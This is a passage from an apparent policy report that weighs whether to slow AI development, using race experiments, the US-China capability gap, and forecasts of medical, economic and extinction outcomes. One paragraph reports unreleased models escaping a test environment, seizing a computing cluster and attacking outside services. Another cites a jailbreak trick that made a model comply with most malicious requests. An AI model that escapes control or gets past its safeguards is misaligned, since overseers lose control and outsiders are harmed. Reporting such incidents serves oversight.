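The full proof must handle many dates and levels, where a firm may also hold back to keep its options open. A second theorem covers a finite number of levels. Among the rules with the best worst case over both learning and preferences, only the adaptive speed limit gives the regulator no reason to rewrite it later. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that the results still hold if waiting gives people time to make a bad technology safe, though the limit itself changes.

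The theorem's worst-case guarantee covers surprises about the firm but not errors in the regulator's estimate of the danger, because the regulator starts with a single probability that the technology is bad. The model also includes no rival and assumes that the only harm from waiting is postponed benefits.

Adding a rival to the example changes the answer. Suppose that if the firm holds back, a rival builds the technology instead, and the rival's version has only a 50 percent chance of being good. Holding back then has an expected value of −10 for society. If the firm's version has a 70 percent chance of being good, the regulator should now let the firm go ahead, since its expected value of −2 is better than −10.

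A speed limit may also stop being enough. Suppose the firm privately learns that the chance is 55 percent and loses nothing if the rival takes over. It holds back, which leaves society with −10, although going ahead would have given −8. To prevent this, the regulator would need a way to make the firm go faster, which a speed limit cannot do.

Without a rival, Gan's model would have no deadline, and a lab could meet the ceiling at any productivity above zero by doing safety research for long enough, even if it took decades. The deadline is a crude stand-in for a rival, because a 12-month delay does the lab no harm in the race and a 13-month delay counts as failure, whether the rival is reckless, careful or willing to slow down too.

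## Experiments and observations on how rivals respond to a slowdown

No government has yet halted its leading AI developers, so nobody has seen whether a rival would race ahead, slow down too, or struggle without anyone to copy. The closest thing to a test is a laboratory game. The only other evidence is the record of how closely Chinese developers follow American ones and how carefully each side works.

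### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people recruited online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, a player chose between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned a point or two each round, and an unsafe choice earned more than a safe one whatever the other player did.

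Unsafe choices could cost the winner everything. A player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose all the points from the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Of 471 recruits, 338 ended up in the main analysis. The last two columns of the table give the points each player could expect from a nine-round race, according to the payoffs:

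| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices after round 1 | If both always play safe | If both always play unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, players chose unsafe development more than half the time. A player who chooses it in one of nine rounds, against an opponent who is always safe, wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback and can expect about 99 points instead of 59. Because a lead of half a step wins the full prize, players are probably more tempted to be unsafe than they would be in a race where small leads matter less.

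The experimenters' two main preregistered predictions were that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60 percent and that a person's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither, but the 10 percent group, which they added later, played unsafe somewhat more often than the others.

How players reacted to each other is more relevant to a slowdown. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. This suggests that restraint by one side encourages restraint by the other, but the pattern could also arise because some pairs consist of two reckless people, who both play unsafe often even if neither reacts to the other. A second regression allows for such differences between pairs. In it, a rival's unsafe move raises a 50 percent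 chance of unsafe play to only 57 percent for a player who has just played safe, and this effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just played safe, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This effect was no longer significant when the experimenters left out each player's first move. In a simpler version, players who were ahead chose unsafe development slightly more often. These analyses were all exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as cause and effect.

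The game also leaves out much of what matters for AI. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could also kill people who had been careful. Players could not negotiate or sign an agreement. They always saw each other's last move, but a government might not know for months that a rival had slowed down.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of AI models into one index. By this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it about eight months behind the leading American models.

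News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 9 percent for May and 6 percent for June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent.

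Since January 2026, the best models with freely downloadable weights have scored 8 points below the best closed models on Epoch AI's index. That gap is only about 5 percent of GPT-5's score of 150, but it represents four months of progress.

The gap also depends on the task. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had nearly erased the American lead. Kimi had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see). But British and American government testers found it well behind at hacking. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American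 models.

Measuring the gap between Chinese and American models in months takes some judgment because companies release models only every few weeks or months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that comparing a Chinese model with the next American model above or below it overstates or understates the gap, so it is better to fit smooth curves to both countries' results. Outsiders can also test only the models that companies give them, while the real race may be between models that companies keep to themselves.

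### Chips, copying and money

China is much further behind in hardware than in models. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch's comparison from the same month, put this at about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The world's largest site in August 2024 had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, and the record has doubled every seven months since, according to Epoch AI. By this measure, one of China's biggest data centers is about 27 months behind, more than three times the lag in models.

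Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to close this gap soon. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce, and in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable supply as Huawei. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. At those 2028 ratios, Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

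Chinese companies have kept up partly by using American chips. *2028* (2026), a policy essay by the American developer Anthropic, cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others for diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. When Anthropic wrote the essay in May, export law covered selling chips but not renting them out remotely. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

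The United States could also reduce its own advantage by exporting chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips there in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

The other shortcut is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such outputs. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that these campaigns are serious but don't fully explain China's progress, because distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and Chinese labs have made real innovations. Neither Anthropic nor Chan estimates how much of the progress comes from distillation.

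Late in 2026 the gap may be widening again. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Chan thinks export controls slow China in the near term but may speed up its chip industry in the long run. He notes that Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023.

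### How long catching up would take

With less to copy, Chinese companies would probably slow down if American progress stopped. A rough estimate of the time they would need to catch up is

months to catch up = present lag / share of its speed that the rival keeps.

With a lag of seven months, a rival that kept its full speed would catch up in seven months, and one that kept half its speed would take 14. Epoch's historical range of four to 14 months for the lag widens the estimate to between four and 28 months. The AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year, which Gan's simulations use as a deadline, fits a seven-month lag and a rival that keeps nearly 60 percent of its speed. These calculations combine a measured lag with a guess about how much of its speed the rival would keep.

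An official who can't rule out any part of this range and wants to stay ahead in the worst case has to plan for four months. A three-month pause would probably be short enough, while a one-year pause might not be. Overtaking might take longer than catching up, because distillation can bring a model close to the one it copies but can't easily make it better than that one.

The official also has to watch more than one company. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. The lead depends on the fastest of them, and any agreement would have to bind them all.

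### How much of the lead safety would cost

People who disagree about slowing down often begin with different estimates of the lead. All of the following are judgments:

| Who | American lead | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first scenario | 12 to 24 months in 2028 | Tighter chip controls and less distillation |
| Anthropic, second scenario | A few months in 2028 | No further action, or looser controls |
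| AI Futures Project | 3 to 6 months through 2028 | Leaky chip controls, and China pooling its chips |
| Scott Alexander | 1 to 2 years | Ten times as much computing power as China |

Anthropic argues that a long lead over Chinese labs would make safety easier. If those labs are close behind, companies will feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments may avoid regulation for fear of losing. This seems plausible, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors away from American chips and from its own models' outputs. Its essay treats the lead mainly as time for democracies to set rules and norms, and does not propose using it to pause.

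*Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, explains why a large advantage in chips might yield only a short lead. The group estimated that the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15 percent, but American chips are spread over many companies. If China pooled most of its chips, its national project would have 10 percent of the world's total, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the leading American company. The group expected this pooling to start in 2026, but the dozens of competing developers Gul describes suggest it has not gone far. The group thinks strict chip controls could preserve a strong lead until 2035 or later, though it would still prefer an agreement.

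Alexander, a blogger who has worked with the AI Futures Project, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the safety rules under discussion would take away almost none of America's lead. These rules require big developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. He estimates that testing would cost about $25 million for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train. People at AI labs told him that delays and extra staff would raise the total to about 1 percent of training costs, and he adds another 1 percent for the next round of rules. A model that could have been ten times as large as China's best would then be about 9.8 times as large.

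If a tenfold advantage is worth one or two years, and each doubling is worth the same amount of time, a 2 percent increase in costs uses up three to six days of the lead. Selling advanced chips to China would reduce the lead far more. Alexander cites a calculation that it could cut the American advantage to about twofold. His argument is convincing for rules about testing and disclosure, but it doesn't apply to a halt, because a one-year pause would use up a year of the lead however little the safety tests cost.

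Official US statements have not drawn this distinction clearly. In early November 2026, President Donald Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they do not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Later that month, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. If Alexander's figures are roughly right, the rules he describes would easily meet Trump's condition, while a long unilateral pause might not.

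### Whether Chinese developers are less careful

In the example of a one-year pause, racing made sense only if the rival's AI was considerably more dangerous than the leader's. The best evidence that this is true of Chinese AI is about misuse. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results, and none had published tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model, given a common trick for bypassing safeguards, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, versus 8 percent for comparable American models.

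Chinese labs also often release their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But the results aren't a fair comparison of the labs' caution, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

A model that refuses malicious users could still escape its developer's control, and the American record on this is not reassuring. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Anthropic has reported similar but less serious incidents. Chinese labs disclose less, so the fact that such reports come from American companies and a British institute doesn't show that Chinese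 labs have had fewer incidents. Leading developers in general have also become less transparent. Their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40, according to a commentary from Fudan University.

The two countries' rules also have different purposes. American state laws such as California's SB 53 make large developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion, a concern that has little to do with losing control of an AI system. Neither approach limits how fast developers can build AI.

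A rival's response to a slowdown may depend as much on its ambitions as on its caution. Chan says Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and robots and are not aiming for AGI, though some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about it. A government with those priorities might not race ahead if the United States paused. But officials who don't believe in superintelligence may also see little reason to take precautions against it, and their priorities could change once they had the lead.

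None of this evidence measures how likely each side's most advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, which the race models require as an input. The refusal rates support the view that Chinese safeguards against misuse are weaker, but they don't show whether the chance of losing control is twice as high in China, four times as high or about the same.

### Signs of mutual restraint

The United States and China have an official dialogue on AI. IFP wants the US government to use it to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of checking compliance, which suggests that the dialogue has not yet done either. Reuters reported that in talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

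On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the proposal could at least bring them into the same talks. But these aims don't include slowing AI development, and no country has yet slowed down because another did.

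People disagree about what would persuade China to show restraint. Anthropic thinks talks on safety go best when the United States has a large lead. Alexander suggests that if America took safety seriously, Chinese officials who favor caution would have more room to act. The laboratory game weakly supports Alexander's view, but its players were equals with a pound or two at stake. Some evidence suggests that a big lead can alarm a rival. After Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared China to someone sharpening swords while the other side had brought out a Gatling gun.

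Even a rival willing to slow down would have to prove that it had. IFP proposes prize competitions, a consortium to develop verification technology, and a data center built so that inspectors can check everything that happens in it. These are plans for prototypes, so they wouldn't give inspectors usable tools right away. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States also has a more basic problem, because it can't know how China uses its computing power without better information about who has the chips.

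Alexander points out that tags reporting a chip's location would make smuggling harder and an international pause easier to monitor. A government could therefore support them whether it expected a race or an agreement. However, China would have to accept American tracking devices in its data centers or develop a system that both sides trusted.

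## Data and forecasts on what a delay would cost

Even if every rival joined a pause and inspectors could confirm it, the pause would postpone any benefits AI would have brought in the meantime and leave the world exposed for longer to any war or pandemic that AI might have prevented. Nobody can measure either effect directly, but recent data and surveys give a rough idea of their size.

### Deaths and new medicines

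About 63.1 million people died in 2025, or 173,000 a day, according to UN projections that Statistics Times (2025) reprinted. By a common rough estimate, two thirds of all deaths, about 42 million a year, come from diseases of aging such as heart disease, cancer and dementia, though the share depends on which diseases are included.

Medicine also improves without AI, so a delay would mean losing only what AI would have added. IPS News reports that global life expectancy rose from 46 years in 1950 to 74 today, an average gain of more than four months a year.

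So far AI has added little that patients can use. One of its most advanced products is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In the company's 12-week trial of 71 patients, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 milliliters more air than at the start, according to its *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial* (2026). That is encouraging, but the trial was too small and too short to show that the drug keeps people alive.

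On September 9, 2026, Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators normally require before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

AI has mainly shortened the steps before human testing. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said the company takes 9 to 18 months to reach a drug candidate, which then moves at "the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Doctors still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results. Factories then have to make the drug, and clinics have to deliver it to patients.

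Clinical trials take nearly 7.5 years on average, according to OpenAI. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to find a drug candidate from four years to one. The whole process would then take about 8.5 years instead of 11.5, and even instant discovery would leave the 7.5 years of trials.

### Decades of progress in a few years

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He thought the results might include treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, an end to most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan. He also thought clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any effect.

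In June 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, paid more attention to regulators. He wrote that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline and that without reforms, AI will "simply jam or overload this system". He thinks AI may soon replace some of the slow steps:

- predicting whether a drug is toxic, which now requires tests on several animal species
- choosing the right dose, so that trials need to try fewer of them
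- simulating part of the comparison group, so that trials need fewer patients
- finding early signs that a treatment works, which matters most for aging and brain diseases

These are possibilities that regulators would first have to accept, and none of them removes the need to give the drug to people.

Shimabukuro (2026) compared Amodei's medical predictions with results so far and concluded that AI can get a drug into human trials but has not shortened the whole path to a safe, widely used medicine. Shimabukuro wrote the article with ChatGPT's help, which makes it a weak source. The comparison is also premature, because the five to ten years Amodei's predictions cover begin only when powerful AI arrives.

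Forecasts from a large panel are a more serious challenge. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry, along with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the institute chose them. In June and July 2026, it asked what would happen if AI progressed slowly, and what would happen if by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median experts' answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*:

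| | Latest figure | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |

The experts expect even extremely capable AI to add only ten years to American lives by the end of the century. Many forecasters doubted that drugs found by AI would soon do much against the three infectious diseases, because people die of them mainly where health systems are poor.

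If a successful launch added ten years to the 40 that people now have left on average, the highest extinction risk worth accepting in Bostrom's launch-now-or-never model would be 20 percent instead of 97. His 1,400 years are far more than most forecasters expect. This doesn't refute him, because superintelligence might do more than the AI in the panel's rapid scenario.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* checked 38 predictions from the institute's 2022 tournament and found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology. Their record therefore gives no clear reason to think they underestimate what AI will do for medicine.

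### Growth so far

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau had first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the revision to consumer spending and to business investment, which the AI build-out helped to raise.

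One fast quarter is weak evidence of explosive growth. In 2025, growth was 4 percent in the second quarter and 0.2 percent in the fourth. Building data centers can also raise output for a while even if the AI inside them makes nobody more productive. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the build-out has raised US output by only about 0.3 percent, because the country imports most of the equipment. Including the stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6 percent.

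Productivity, or output per hour, is a better sign of what AI contributes. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but only 2.1 percent over the whole year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Output per hour doubles in 33 years at 2.1 percent a year, but would double in about seven at the 10 percent that Jones's planner expected from AI.

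In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on productivity and that the recent improvement probably has causes older than generative AI. They also note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Today's figures don't show whether explosive growth is coming, since people who expect it and people who don't could both have predicted them. If Jones is right that the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest of the economy, growth could stay ordinary until AI can do nearly everything and then rise quickly.

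The panel's median expert expects rapid AI progress to raise growth in rich countries from about 2 percent a year to 5 percent in 2050, and gives a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent. If AI raises growth from 2 to 5 percent, a one-year delay leaves the economy about 3 percent smaller at every later date than it would have been. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, the same delay leaves it about 7 percent smaller. With a gamma of 2, losses of this size matter little compared with even a small change in extinction risk.

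Poorer countries might lose less from a delay. The median expert on a forecasting panel expects their economies to grow by close to 6 percent in 2050 even with rapid AI progress, about the same rate as in the 2000s. Some forecasters fear that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries. The panel also expects people's satisfaction with their lives to barely change, however AI develops.

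### When the benefits would arrive

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80 percent that AGI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert forecast was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster forecast was 2047.

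The experts' combined figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher much sooner, in 2027. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, since AI could automate its own research well before it outperforms lawyers and architects at an acceptable price.

The panel's timelines may already be out of date. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey closed, the independent evaluator METR had already measured 3.1 hours. In November, METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours with 50 percent reliability.

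If AGI is 24 years away, most of the benefits that a delay would postpone are also far off, and many people alive today would die before receiving them with or without the delay. If it is a year or two away, the case for speed is stronger because people now alive would lose much more from a delay, but the case for delay is also stronger because safety researchers have had the least time to prepare.

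### Other catastrophes during the wait

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is still the most detailed comparison of AI with other dangers. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in each danger. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The median estimates for 2100 were:

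| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 1% | 0.002% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Nuclear war is a likely cause of hundreds of millions of deaths but an unlikely cause of human extinction. Both groups considered AI the most likely cause of extinction.

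The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction. This may explain part of the difference between the groups.

Subtracting the median estimate for AI from the median total leaves an extinction risk from other sources of about 0.6 percent by 2100 for superforecasters and 3 percent for experts. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 0.01 and 0.04 percent a year, both well below the 0.1 percent that Trammell and Aschenbrenner used in their simulation. The subtraction is crude, but the results give little support to the idea that a delay of a year or two would expose humanity to a large extinction risk from other sources.

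The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarizes the panel's answers to newer questions in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15 percent. The forecasters said speed adds danger because it leaves less time to adapt. But the slow and rapid scenarios may differ in more than the pace of AI, and neither describes a one-year delay.

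Individual forecasters disagree far more than the medians suggest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Forecasters in the group Samotsvety (2024) gave estimates for roughly the next decade that ranged from 1 to 40 percent for an AI disaster and from 10 to 40 percent for a third world war.

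Forecasts also depend on how catastrophe is defined. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, $100 billion in damage was enough to count as a catastrophe, and experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing one by 2030. That result sounds much more alarming than the panel's figures partly because of this definition.

AI that falls short of superintelligence probably makes pandemics more likely for now. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported in July that 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Amodei thinks faster medical research could help defend against biological attacks, but those defenses have to reach billions of people before a single attack succeeds. There are no comparable estimates of AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war.

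The panel's figures suggest that AI has little net effect on other dangers. With rapid progress, the total risk is 15 percent and AI accounts for 10, which leaves about 5 percent for everything else. With slow progress, the AI risk is 2 percent, which the experts put at roughly 30 percent of the total. That implies a total of about 7 percent, which again leaves about 5 percent for everything else. If that is right, a delay would neither prolong nor reduce those dangers much, at least until AI can do more to prevent them.

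### One year in lives

These figures make it possible to compare a year of lost medical progress with a reduction in extinction risk. The world has about 8.3 billion people, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026). Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point therefore saves an expected 83 million people now alive. If D is the share of yearly deaths that AI would prevent, a one-year delay costs 63.1 million × D lives. The two are equal when extinction risk falls by

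63.1 million × D / 8.3 billion.

| Deaths AI would prevent in the year gained | Lives lost through a one-year delay | Fall in extinction risk that saves as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 million | 0.008 percentage points |
| 10% | 6.3 million | 0.08 percentage points |
| 50% | 31.6 million | 0.38 percentage points |

In every row, a full percentage point saves more people than would die because of the delay. In the first row, it saves as many people as would die because of a 131-year delay. The equivalent delay is 13 years in the second row and 2.6 years in the third.

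The second row is close to what the panel expects from rapid AI progress by 2100. In a population of constant size, yearly deaths equal the population divided by life expectancy, so raising life expectancy from 85 to 95 years cuts deaths by about 10 percent. The third row would require something like the halving of death rates that Jones considered.

Slow trials postpone the deaths caused by a delay but don't reduce their number. Suppose AI takes twenty years to bring annual deaths down by 10 percent. Delaying the whole process by a year would still add about 6.3 million deaths over the two decades.

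Counting lives instead of years of life may make delay look worse than it is. Most people who die in a given year are old, and a new drug might give them ten more years, whereas extinction would take an average of 40 years from each person. Measured in years of life, a fall in extinction risk of only about 0.1 percentage points would offset even the loss in the third row. If AI cured aging, the two measures would no longer differ in this way, because anyone who died, old or young, would lose the same long future.

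A delay also leaves people exposed for longer to other extinction risks that AI might remove, which adds slightly to the harm of waiting. If AI would have removed all of these risks at once, a one-year delay would add at most 0.04 percentage points to the risk of extinction, or about 3 million expected deaths.

Whether a delay is worthwhile then depends on how much danger there is to remove. For the concerned group, with its 20 percent risk, a year's delay in the 10 percent row pays off if it removes one part in 260 of the danger. For the skeptics, with their 0.12 percent, it has to remove nearly two thirds. In the 50 percent row, a skeptic should reject the delay even if it made AI perfectly safe. (Both calculations treat every existential catastrophe as extinction and leave out the other dangers.)

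An official who uses maxmin expected utility would assume that AI's medical benefits are small. If AI could prevent anywhere from 1 to 50 percent of deaths in the year gained, acceleration has its lowest expected utility at 1 percent, while the number of deaths during a delay is the same across that range. At 1 percent, the delay has to lower extinction risk by only 0.008 percentage points, plus whatever the other dangers add. But the official also has to assume that safety research is as unproductive as it plausibly could be. If a year of research might achieve nothing, the rule favors acceleration even for the smallest medical gain.

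### Delaying new models and delaying the use of old ones

A pause in training frontier models would leave the existing ones in use. Rentosertib's remaining years of testing don't depend on a better model, so such a pause need not delay its approval. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so they could get much more out of existing systems. A training pause would lose the lives in the table only if existing systems couldn't have saved them.

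Restricting existing systems has a more immediate cost. The median forecast in the panel's June and July survey was that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, or $5,400 for a year. A minority of heavy users greatly raises this average. If AI progresses rapidly, the forecast for 2030 is $1,500 a month. A pause in training would put some of that increase at risk, and a ban on use would also remove the $450 in monthly value that users already get.

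The proposals for slowing AI would cause different losses from among these. Making companies use all their computing power to serve customers would delay only new models, whereas Gan's learn-then-replay rule would also cut customers off from existing ones.

Governments may find it easier to restrict a finished model than to stop its training. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The panel's median expert gave a 50 percent chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would block or limit a model's initial release on safety grounds. Such restrictions can keep dangerous abilities from people who might misuse them, such as someone trying to start an epidemic, but they do less about a system that escapes during training or testing.

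A training pause could also hurt the economy if investors stopped building data centers. Furman estimates that losing both the build-out and the stock market gains would lower US output by roughly the 0.6 percent they have added, and would do so faster than they added it. Demand from existing users might keep part of the construction going.

Governments could offset some of the medical harm of a delay. If regulators adopted reforms like Amodei's and cut a year from the seven or eight years a drug spends in development, patients would get drugs already in the pipeline sooner, even while training of new AI models was paused.
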